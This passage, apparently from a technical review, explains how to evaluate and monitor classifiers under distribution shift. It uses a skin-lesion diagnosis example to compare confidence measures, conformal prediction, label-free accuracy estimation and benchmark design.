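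This rule would catch Q, but the doctor would refer every patient whose combined cancer probability lies between 0.015 and 0.70, including many with harmless lesions. Like the correction for label shift, the rule also relies on very small probabilities being roughly right. Most experiments on selective classification, including those of Liang and colleagues, treat all errors as equally bad, so they don't test rules of this kind.

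### Detecting errors or detecting shift?

Research on misclassified cases, unfamiliar inputs, selective classification and the measurement of uncertainty addressed nearly the same problem, but until a few years ago each field used its own tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from all four fields on six image collections. The tests included corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and classes absent from training. Each method was scored by the area under its risk-coverage curve.

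The table gives this average error rate for two methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Both use a network pretrained on ImageNet. One method takes the highest probability as its confidence, and the other measures how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images.

| Test images | Highest probability | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
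| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

Results on the other collections were similar. No method from the literature beat the highest probability across the range of shifts, and methods for unfamiliar inputs had an advantage mainly when the true class was new. But even the best method can perform poorly. When a smaller network used the highest probability on BREEDS, a collection based on ImageNet, its average error rate rose from 0.8 percent on ordinary images to 17.5 percent on new subtypes.

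Jaeger and colleagues also criticise tests that score a method on detecting shift when its stated purpose is to detect errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 photographs from the old hospital and 30 of 100 from the new one. A perfect shift detector refers all 100 new photographs, including 70 with correct labels, and accepts all 10 wrong labels from the old hospital. It gets a perfect score for detecting shift, although a perfect error detector would have referred only the 40 mislabelled photographs.

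Another problem is that a method may score well because its classifier makes errors that are easy to spot. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. On the usual measure of how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones, it had beaten a simple alternative that averages the probabilities over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, however, the alternative had the lower average error rate, 6.7 percent against 7.3, because it also made the classifier more accurate.

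Some earlier comparisons probably underrated the highest probability as a measure of confidence because of rounding. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits and round values very close to 1 up to exactly 1, which erases the order of the most confident cases. With the pretrained network on CIFAR-10, this happened in 82 percent of cases. Storing the probabilities with 64 bits reduced the average error rate from 0.35 to 0.10 percent.

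### The gap between the two leading classes

The highest probability has another weakness, which Liang and colleagues demonstrate. Temperature scaling leaves every label unchanged but can change which cases a hospital refers. Here are two vectors before and after scaling with a temperature of 0.5:

| Vector | Highest probability | After scaling | Ratio of the two highest, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
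| (0.60, 0.39, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 3.7 |

A hospital that could keep only one of these cases would keep the first before scaling and the second after scaling. Liang et al. therefore use the margin, the difference between the two highest raw scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio in the last column. Scaling multiplies all margins by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.

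The tests of the margin used mixtures of familiar and shifted data. The ImageNet mixture includes corrupted images and images from unknown classes, the wildlife photographs include new locations, and the product reviews include new users. The table gives two average error rates, one over the thresholds that keep at most the most confident tenth of cases and one over all thresholds.

| Data | Margin, top tenth | Highest probability, top tenth | Margin, all thresholds | Highest probability, all thresholds |
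|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.3% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Wildlife | 1.8% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Reviews | 1.8% | 1.9% | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The margin was far better among the most confident ImageNet cases and about as good elsewhere. Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs generally did worse than both, much as Jaeger and colleagues found. These figures show only how well each measure ranks the cases. A hospital must also choose a threshold in advance, from data that may not resemble its new patients.

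The margin would not flag Q. In both P and Q, the leading class is 97 times as probable as the next, so the margins are equally large. In R, the margin is zero.

### How wrong could the model be?

Detavernier and De Bock take another approach, which they call robustness quantification. They calculate how wrong the model could be before its predicted label would change, rather than how uncertain the prediction is. The method needs a generative classifier, which estimates how often each combination of class and features occurs. For example, it might estimate the share of patients who are over 60, have an itchy lesion and have a melanoma.

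Let a be the estimated probability that a patient has both the observed features and the most likely class, and let b be the same for the runner-up. Now replace a fraction ε of the model's distribution with an arbitrary one. In the worst case, the replacement gives all its probability to the runner-up together with these features. The label is no longer secure once

(1 − ε) b + ε ≥ (1 − ε) a

The smallest such ε is (a − b) / (1 + a − b), the global robustness of the prediction.

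Suppose two patients both receive forecast Q, but one has a combination of features found in 10 percent of patients and the other has one found in 0.1 percent. For the first patient, a − b is 0.96 × 0.10, and the robustness is about 0.088. For the second, the robustness is about 0.001. The classifier's confidence is the same for both, but a much smaller change in the distribution could change the second patient's label. A hospital could therefore use robustness to refer patients with forecasts like Q whose combination of features is rare.

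A second, local version changes the parts of the model separately. Detavernier and De Bock first tried both versions on artificial data with three classes, using naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They trained it on as few as 25 cases from a shifted distribution. As the training sets became smaller and the shift grew, accuracy among the kept cases fell less when they selected cases by robustness than by ordinary measures of uncertainty.

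Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, repeated the comparison on 14 public datasets. Local robustness gave the best results on 6 with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests, a more flexible model. With only 50 training cases and random errors in 20 percent of the feature values, it was best on 9 of 14 with naive Bayes. Many differences were small, but on one heart dataset local robustness did clearly worse than the best uncertainty measure, with an average accuracy among kept cases of 0.913 against 0.955.

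The researchers also combined the two approaches by averaging each case's position in the two rankings. They report that the combination usually won, but they count ties as wins. With naive Bayes, it beat both individual rankings on 8 datasets when it used global robustness and on 4 when it used local robustness. With generative forests, the training procedure mostly used just one of the two rankings.

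All features in these experiments were discrete, and 10 of the 14 datasets had only two classes. The results are therefore encouraging for small tables of patient data but provide little evidence about photographs or about how a classifier divides probability among wrong classes.

### Naming several classes

A program can also report a prediction set, a list of classes that is supposed to contain the true one. One simple method adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 95 percent. For example, a doctor might take a biopsy whenever the set contains a cancer.

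| Forecast | Prediction set | Size | Contains melanoma | Action | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Carcinoma | 1 | No | Biopsy | 0 |
| Q | Mole | 1 | No | Discharge | 20 |
| R | Carcinoma, mole, keratosis | 3 | No | Biopsy | 0 |

R's set contains three of the four classes but omits the true one. It still leads to the right action, because one of the wrong classes is also a cancer.

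This method takes the probabilities at face value, so nothing guarantees that 95 percent of the sets contain the true class. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee without requiring accurate probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The hospital sets aside labelled cases that it did not use for training, say 99.
2. For each of these calibration cases, the evaluator computes a score that is high when the true class looks implausible. A common choice is 1 − p_y.
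3. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For n cases and a target of 95 percent, the cutoff is the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 95th.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every class k for which 1 − p_k is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.92, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.08. This gives P, Q and R the same sets as in the table. The cutoff would have to be at least 0.99 to include melanoma at a probability of 0.01, and all three sets would then contain all four classes.

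The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new patient's score for the true class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the scores, apart from ties. There is at least a 95 percent chance that it is among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true class. The share of sets that contain the true class is called coverage, but in selective classification the same word means the share of cases kept.

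The guarantee holds on average over all patients. If 5 percent of them have a melanoma, the sets could omit melanoma for all of that 5 percent and still reach 95 percent coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that the guarantee also averages over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give lower coverage.

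### What reweighting restores

At a new hospital, cases with implausible true classes may be more common than among the calibration cases. The new patient's score is then more likely to be near the top, and coverage falls. Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = frequency of inputs like x in the new data / their frequency in the old data

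Suppose a hospital has 1,000 calibration photographs, 200 taken in bright light and 800 in dim light. The score exceeds the cutoff of 0.92 for 34 of the bright photographs and 16 of the dim ones, or 5 percent of all the photographs. At the new hospital, 80 percent of photographs are bright.

| Photographs | Old share | New share | Weight | Missed by the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 20% | 80% | 4 | 17% |
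| Dim | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 2% |

Without reweighting, the sets would miss the true class for 0.80 × 17% + 0.20 × 2% = 14 percent of patients. The weighted calibration data give the same figure, so the evaluator raises the cutoff until the weighted share of scores above it is 5 percent. (The exact method also counts the new case's own weight, as if its score were infinitely high.) If the new cutoff is 0.97, the sets contain every class with a probability of at least 0.03. This restores coverage to 95 percent, but Q's set still contains only mole.

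Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses a common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases, which is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, that gives 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308. The 1,000 weighted photographs therefore give about as much precision as 308 unweighted ones, and coverage will vary more from one calibration sample to the next.

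Reweighting needs the same conditions here as in recalibration. The class probabilities for each input must be unchanged, and the old data must cover every kind of case found in the new data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the standard method assumes the new distribution does not depend on the training data. That assumption could fail if a hospital used the classifier to choose which patients to examine next. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also applies reweighting to label shift, where only the class shares have changed.

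The weights are rarely known, and according to *KMM-CP* (2026), the guarantee is exact only when they are. They are hardest to estimate for inputs that are common in the new data but rare in the old. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that ordinary estimates tend to be too high for these inputs and that coverage can fail badly. It proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly more than the desired coverage. Pournaderi also raises the target, but does so to obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability for the calibration sample a hospital has. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a guarantee for several coverage targets at once when the weights have an upper limit.

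None of this ensures that each group of patients gets the promised coverage. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that weighting restores average coverage but can leave coverage low for particular inputs. In the example, sets formed with the new cutoff might still omit the true class for 6 percent of the bright photographs and 1 percent of the dim ones. Coverage is zero for patients with basal-cell carcinoma, whatever the weights, because that class has no entry in the vector.

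### Coverage, size and cost

Good coverage does not guarantee good decisions either. In the example of the 1,000 melanomas, classifier A sometimes returns forecast P and classifier B sometimes returns forecast Q. Each prediction set contains the classes with a probability of at least 0.08, and the doctor again takes a biopsy if the set contains a cancer. In the last row, forecast R replaces B's forecast in its 150 failures.

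| Classifier | Coverage | Average size | Average realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B, with R instead of Q | 85% | 1.3 | 0 |

B has better coverage than A and sets of the same size, but sends 150 patients with melanoma home. Replacing Q with R makes the sets larger and leaves coverage unchanged, but eliminates the harm. An evaluator therefore needs to report coverage, set size and the resulting harm separately. The test must also include harmless lesions, because otherwise a program that always names all four classes would show perfect coverage and no harm.

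Turning a vector into a set can also discard information the doctor needs. Suppose the vector is (0.04, 0.04, 0.90, 0.02), in the usual order of melanoma, carcinoma, mole and keratosis. The set contains only mole, so the doctor sends the patient home. But the two cancers have a combined probability of 0.08, above her threshold of 1/21, so she would have ordered a biopsy if she had seen the vector. The sets would be more useful to her if the program added the cancers' probabilities before forming them.

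### Language models that can answer "I don't know"

In multiple-choice tests for language models, abstaining can be one of the answers. Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for it, so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that takes account of how much probability the model gives to "I don't know":

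DCS = (p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_idk)

DCS stands for Distributional Correctness Score, p_c is the probability of the correct answer, P_W is the combined probability of the wrong ones, and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". The score is 1 for complete confidence in the correct answer, −1 for complete confidence in wrong ones, and 0 for certain abstention. Burns compares two models that both give the correct answer 0.40:

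| Model | Correct | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges towards wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.188 |
| Hedges towards abstaining | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.116 |

Evaluators can make wrong answers count more by multiplying P_W by a penalty. With a penalty of 3, putting all the probability on an answer beats abstaining only if that answer has more than a 75 percent chance of being correct. With the standard penalty of 1, the threshold is 50 percent.

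Burns tested six language models with at most 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model had a negative average score. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which its accuracy was 67.8 percent. Burns sees the negative scores as a sign of a strong tendency to hallucinate, which means confidently stating false information.

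The number of answer choices probably explains part of this result. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0 with two choices, 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 with four, and −0.80 with ten. Average scores were between −0.001 and 0.102 on COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which offer two choices. The lowest averages, down to −0.615, were on MMLU Pro, which offers up to ten. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of choices are therefore hard to compare.

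The score is also not proper, as Burns acknowledges. Suppose the evidence justifies giving one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40. A model that reports these probabilities has an expected score of 0.04, while one that puts all its probability on the likelier answer has an expected score of 0.20. Burns argues that test questions have definite answers, so the aim should be trustworthy behaviour, not calibrated probabilities. But people can be uncertain about questions with definite answers, and a doctor who calculates expected costs needs both probabilities.

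Finally, the score uses the total probability given to wrong answers, regardless of how it is divided among them. A language model asked to diagnose the melanoma would score −0.98 whether it gave the probabilities in P, Q or R, if it put none on "I don't know".

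## What can be learned about performance on new data without labels?

The second hospital learns some of its diagnoses quickly, because the laboratory examines every biopsy. When the doctor sends a patient home, nobody examines the lesion, and a missed melanoma may be discovered only months later, perhaps at a different hospital. The hospital therefore learns little from the early labels about failures like forecast Q, which lead to discharges. The photographs and probability vectors are available immediately for every patient, and researchers have developed many methods that try to estimate a classifier's performance from these alone.

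### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose the classifier returns forecast Q for 1,000 lesions at the second hospital, so the doctor discharges all the patients. The lesions could have either of these two sets of diagnoses:

| Situation | Melanomas | Carcinomas | Moles | Keratoses | Accuracy | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q's probabilities are right | 10 | 10 | 970 | 10 | 97% | 400 |
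| Many melanomas look like moles | 300 | 10 | 680 | 10 | 68% | 6,200 |

The photographs and vectors can be the same in both situations, because a photograph doesn't determine the diagnosis. A method that uses only these and the old hospital's data must return the same estimate in both, however many unlabelled photographs it has, so it will be wrong by at least 14.5 percentage points in one of them.

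Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the exact distribution of inputs and classes in the old data, and of inputs in the new data. We can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for the new P(Y | X), the probability of each class given an input. Determining accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

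Suppose there are only two classes, and two classifiers label one kind of photograph differently but agree on all others. The difference between their accuracies shows which class is more common among photographs of that kind, and so which label is better. Anyone who could work out the accuracy of every classifier could therefore work out the best label for every photograph.

### Estimating the new class shares

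If only the class shares have changed, which is called label shift, a hospital can estimate the new shares from the classifier's predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1 percent of patients had the disease. In January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5 percent of patients. The true share may be different because the classifier makes mistakes, but under label shift, the rate of each kind of mistake within each class stays the same.

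For a worked example, suppose a simple classifier sorts lesions into cancers and harmless ones. All lesions look either dark or pale, and the classifier labels the dark ones as cancer. The old hospital has a table of its results, called a confusion matrix:

| True class | Labelled cancer (dark) | Labelled harmless (pale) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

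The method has three steps:

1. The evaluator calculates from the old data that the classifier labels 80 percent of cancers and 10 percent of harmless lesions as cancer.
2. She counts the labels at the new hospital, where the classifier labels 450 of 1,000 lesions, or 45 percent, as cancer.
3. She solves 0.80m + 0.10(1 − m) = 0.45 for m, the new share of cancers, which gives m = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50.

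Half the new lesions are therefore cancers. The classifier is right on 80 percent of the cancers and 90 percent of the other lesions, so its accuracy is 85 percent, down from 89 percent at the old hospital.

With K classes, the evaluator has one such equation for each label:

share labelled i = P(i | 1) s_1 + … + P(i | K) s_K

P(i | k) is the rate at which the classifier gave label i to cases of class k in the old data, and s_k is the unknown share of class k in the new data. Lipton and colleagues also require that every class in the new data occurred in the old data, but basal-cell carcinoma did not. The equations must have a single solution. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. In the example, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of lesions labelled cancer changes the estimate of m by 1.4 points. If the classifier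 labelled 50 percent of cancers and 40 percent of harmless lesions as cancer, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

The method fails when a misleading feature changes the error rates. If the feature makes the classifier miss more cancers, the method's estimate of the number of cancers falls. Suppose half the new lesions are cancers, but the classifier recognises only 50 percent of them because of the bright light. It then labels 30 percent of all lesions as cancer, and the equation gives m = 0.29 instead of 0.5. The evaluator would expect 57 missed cancers among 1,000 lesions, but there are 250.

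Another way to estimate the shares is maximum likelihood, which finds the class shares that make the new data most probable. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a widely used procedure from 2002. It starts with the old shares, corrects every vector for label shift using the current estimate, averages the corrected vectors to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. In the example, the probability of cancer at the old hospital is 80/170, or 0.47, for a dark lesion and 20/830, or 0.02, for a pale one. The estimated share of cancers rises from 10 percent to 23, 35 and 42 percent, then approaches 50 percent.

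This procedure also assumes label shift, and it needs probabilities that were calibrated on the old data. In one of Moreo's tests, on a yeast dataset, its average error was 10.9 percentage points with logistic regression, which tends to be fairly well calibrated, and 50.8 points with naive Bayes, which often isn't.

### Reweighting for changed inputs

The counts at the new hospital are also compatible with covariate shift, in which dark lesions have become more common but a dark lesion is as likely to be a cancer as before. The evaluator can then estimate performance by reweighting the old labelled cases so that their mix of dark and pale lesions matches the new data. Dark lesions rose from 17 to 45 percent of the total, so each old dark lesion gets a weight of 0.45/0.17, or 2.6, and each old pale one gets 0.55/0.83, or 0.66.

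Photographs don't fall into two simple kinds, so their weights are harder to calculate. Moreo describes one approach, which is to train another classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities. As with recalibration, reweighting works only if the old data contain every kind of input found in the new data.

The table shows what the evaluator would conclude about the 1,000 new lesions under each assumption, if the doctor takes a biopsy whenever the label is "cancer".

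| Assumption | Cancers | Missed cancers | Needless biopsies | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 100 | 50 | 85% | 2,050 |
| Covariate shift | 225 | 13 | 238 | 75% | 503 |

Accuracy is higher under label shift, but the cost is four times as high. The assumption also affects what the doctor should do. Under label shift, 18 percent of the pale lesions are cancers, so she should biopsy everyone, which would reduce the cost to 500. Under covariate shift, 2.4 percent are cancers, which is below her threshold of 1/21, so she should keep discharging patients with pale lesions. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with inputs that follow bell curves, to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

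Some methods allow both kinds of shift at once. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) covers changes in the class proportions and in a few features, and proves when the data are enough to identify them. This might suit a hospital whose patients are older and more often have cancer than those in the training data. A change in lighting that affects the whole photograph would probably be harder to describe this way.

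### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods use the classifier's confidence and don't require specifying the type of shift. The simplest takes the highest probability the classifier gives in each new case and averages these. If the average is 0.80, the estimated accuracy is 80 percent. This estimate is correct if the classifier has top-class calibration on the new data, but classifiers are often overconfident there. A refinement uses samples of old labelled data to learn how accuracy changes with average confidence, then estimates accuracy on the new data from how much the average confidence has changed.

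Garg and colleagues propose using a confidence threshold instead. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 percent of the old hospital's labelled cases. The evaluator finds the confidence that 80 percent of those cases exceed, say 0.70. If 65 percent of the new cases exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 65 percent. The estimate is correct if the share of cases above the threshold still equals the accuracy after the shift, even if the cases above the threshold aren't the ones classified correctly. In their experiments with images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they stress that it must fail for some shifts.

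*ALSA* (2025) compares these methods with a newer one that uses the classifier's raw scores and has two versions. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, on three shifted versions of the CIFAR-10 images.

| Test images | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | ALSA-E | ALSA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New collection, CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| New collection, CIFAR-10.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
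| Corrupted images | 6.6 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The threshold beats average confidence on all three, but the best method differs from one collection to the next.

Neither older method detects failures like Q. For the 1,000 lesions that all receive Q, average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 97 percent, and the threshold method gives 100 percent for any threshold below 0.97. Garg and colleagues also tried a version of the threshold based on entropy, which measures how evenly the vector spreads probability across the classes. But P and Q contain the same four numbers in a different order, so they have the same entropy as well as the same confidence.

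### Agreement between models

Developers can also estimate accuracy by separately training two networks with the same design but different random starting points. The estimate is the share of new cases to which both networks give the same label.

Agreement between networks matches their accuracy under a particular kind of calibration. Suppose that, for some group of lesions, 70 percent of all networks trained the same way would answer "mole" and 30 percent "melanoma". Two randomly chosen networks then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. If 70 percent of these lesions are moles and 30 percent are melanomas, and the networks' answers within the group are unrelated to the true class, a randomly chosen network is also right with probability 0.58.

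But networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same misleading feature. If they all associate bright light with moles, they will agree on nearly every bright photograph, including those of melanomas. According to Garg and colleagues, estimates of this kind are usually poor under shift because they require calibration on the new data.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing methods more broadly for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased by the shift. It adds evidence from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data. Such a model might not have learned the same association between light and moles as the classifier, though it could have its own faults.

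A cautious hospital may prefer a lower limit on accuracy to a best guess. *ODD* (2025) improves on an earlier limit called Dis². The new limits are closer to the true accuracy on average, but they exceed it somewhat more often.

### Three versions of the same problem

Moreo proves that, for two classes, a perfect method for calibrating a classifier for new data, estimating the new class shares or predicting the classifier's accuracy would also solve the other two problems.

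For example, averaging perfectly calibrated cancer probabilities gives the share of cancers. Someone who can predict accuracy perfectly on any group of cases can also calculate this share. In the label-shift example, the classifier is right on 400 of the 450 lesions it labels cancer and on 450 of the 550 it labels harmless. The share of cancers is therefore

0.45 × 400/450 + 0.55 × (1 − 450/550) = 0.50

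A method that finds the share of cancers in any group of lesions can also calibrate the classifier, because the share among lesions with the same score is the calibrated probability for that score.

The doctor needs the method to work on every group. A method that correctly predicts an overall accuracy of 85 percent may still be wrong about the accuracy for the patients she sends home.

Moreo also tested practical methods. To change the inputs, he trained three language models to distinguish positive from negative reviews in one collection and tested them on mixtures with reviews from another. To change the class shares, he used ten datasets in table form and four types of classifier. LEAP, one of the methods in the comparison, solves a system of equations based on label shift. These are the average errors in predicted accuracy, rounded to whole percentage points:

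| Method | Changed inputs | Changed class shares |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 5 | 11 |
| Confidence threshold | 4 | 8 |
| Change in average confidence | 4 | 5 |
| LEAP | 5 | 5 |

The methods helped much more when the class shares changed than when the inputs changed. For input changes, the results varied widely around the averages. For a model trained on reviews of businesses and tested on short film reviews, assuming no change gave an error of 11.3 points, while the confidence threshold gave an error of 2.6. For the same type of model trained on short film reviews and tested on longer ones, assuming no change gave an error of 2.5 points, compared with 5.4 for the threshold.

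Estimating the change in average confidence worked well in both settings. In the experiments on class shares, however, Moreo trained the method on samples with artificially changed class shares, which helped because the test data had the same kind of shift. He concludes that no method is consistently best and that users need better ways to find out which shift they face.

### From accuracy to costs

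The easiest way to estimate costs without labels is to average the expected cost of the doctor's chosen actions over all the new vectors. But this assumes that the probabilities of the wrong classes are accurate, and a confident mistake makes them doubtful. For the 1,000 lesions that receive Q, the estimated total is 400, whether the realised cost is 400 or 6,200.

LEAP is more useful here than methods that predict only accuracy, because it estimates the whole confusion matrix. With four classes, the matrix has 16 entries, including how many melanomas the classifier labels as carcinomas and how many as moles. To estimate the average cost, the hospital could replace the predicted labels with the doctor's actions. The old data show how often the doctor would take each action, such as discharging the patient, for each disease. The hospital would multiply each rate by the disease's estimated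 share of the new data and by the cost of that action for that disease, then add up the results. This again assumes label shift, so the old rates would no longer apply if, for example, bright light made the classifier mistake more melanomas for moles.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates several measures besides accuracy. It calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class. In the old data, for example, the average confidence of the cases the classifier labels "mole" must match the share of those labels that are correct. The final estimate combines several such methods.

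The researchers tested it on two image collections whose training data had a few common classes and many rare ones. They also tested it on a skin-lesion classifier with seven classes, which they trained on one collection and applied to seven others from different institutions. The table gives the average errors over the three tasks, in percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of a class's cases that the classifier recognises, precision is the share of the cases it assigns to a class that belong to that class, and F1 combines the two.

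| Estimated measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

The accuracy estimates are good, but the doctor needs to know how many melanomas the classifier misses, and the average error for sensitivity is five times the error for accuracy. One of the tasks has 100 classes, which probably raises the average, but the error for sensitivity was still 9.5 points on the image task with ten classes. The researchers also chose a separate combination of methods for each task and measure, so a hospital using the tool on a new problem might see larger errors.

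Accuracy also remains difficult to estimate when the class proportions change a lot. When the ten-class test contained only the two classes that were rarest in training, calibrating each class separately reduced the average error in estimated accuracy only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. A clinic that sees mostly melanomas could face a similar problem.

MOVAL also discards the information that separates failures like P from failures like Q. To estimate anything beyond accuracy, it usually keeps the calibrated confidence in the predicted class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The researchers tried a method that preserves more of the original vector, but neither was consistently better in early tests, so they chose the faster one. Here is its effect on two forecasts, assuming that calibration leaves the highest probability unchanged:

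| Forecast (melanoma, carcinoma, mole, keratosis) | Expected cost of discharge | After equal division |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.29, 0.69, 0.01) | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.69, 0.29) | 0.4 | 4.1 |

The original forecasts lead to different actions, a biopsy and a discharge, but become identical after the division. This may have little effect on an estimate of average sensitivity, but it makes the vectors unsuitable for estimating the cost of biopsy decisions.

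### What a small labelled sample adds

Estimating accuracy from a random sample of labelled cases from the new hospital requires no assumption about the type of shift. If the true accuracy is 75 percent, an estimate from 100 such cases is off by about 3.5 percentage points on average. That is about as good as the best label-free methods in these tests, and the error stays the same when the assumptions behind those methods fail.

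A few labels can also show which assumption is wrong. In the example with dark and pale lesions, suppose the hospital follows up 50 randomly chosen patients with pale lesions. It should find about nine cancers under label shift and about one under covariate shift. The result would usually be enough to decide whether the other patients with pale lesions need biopsies. Unlike the methods based on class shares, the follow-up could also reveal a disease that has no entry in the probability vector.

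Li and colleagues recommend such a sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed, and suggest recalibrating if necessary. They consider their precision estimates only a rough guide when the class shares differ or the disease is very rare, and advise confirming them with a modest number of labels. Their tool assumes that both hospitals define the diseases the same way and have similar patients.

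The main weakness of a small random sample is that it can miss rare failures. If 1 percent of patients have a melanoma that receives forecast Q, a sample of 100 patients has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Yet in 1,000 patients, these failures would produce a total loss of 200, the same as 200 needless biopsies.

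## How should tests be built to find failures under shift?

Developers test classifiers on data that differ from the training data in some known way so that hospitals can learn about failures like forecast Q before using a classifier on patients. Each kind of test can find some failures but will miss others.

### Holding out whole hospitals

Developers can keep all the data from one hospital or one period out of training and test on it, instead of splitting cases at random. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets for such tests, with shifts between hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries and years.

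The Camelyon17 dataset contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier has to say whether the centre of a patch contains breast-cancer tissue. The researchers trained it on patches from three hospitals, used a fourth hospital to choose the settings, and tested on the fifth, whose slides looked least like the others. They repeated the training ten times. Half the patches contain a tumour, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

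| Test patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 |

The fifth hospital's slides might be harder to classify even without a shift. To check this, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 percent, so the shift accounts for much of the drop.

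The fourth and fifth hospitals gave very different results, so a test at one outside hospital is a poor guide to the next. The number of patches also makes the test look more precise than it is, because all 85,054 test patches come from ten slides. If n cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 85,054 patches would be worth about 100.

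Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which shift does a lot of harm, and they list others on which it did little. Their benchmark therefore can't show how often a new hospital lowers a classifier's performance. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so it also can't show how a classifier divides probability among several wrong ones.

Researchers still use these datasets. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses three of them to test calibration, and *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) uses Camelyon17. Newer medical tests cover more sites. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) combines 15 public datasets from 12 countries or regions and tests 15 models on data from outside their training sources.

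Developers can create a shift within data from a single source by splitting the data into dissimilar parts. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) divides tissue images into parts that look different to the model, then compares the results with those from a random split. It also tests the models on distorted images, where the largest models, with over a billion parameters, were no more robust than medium-sized ones.

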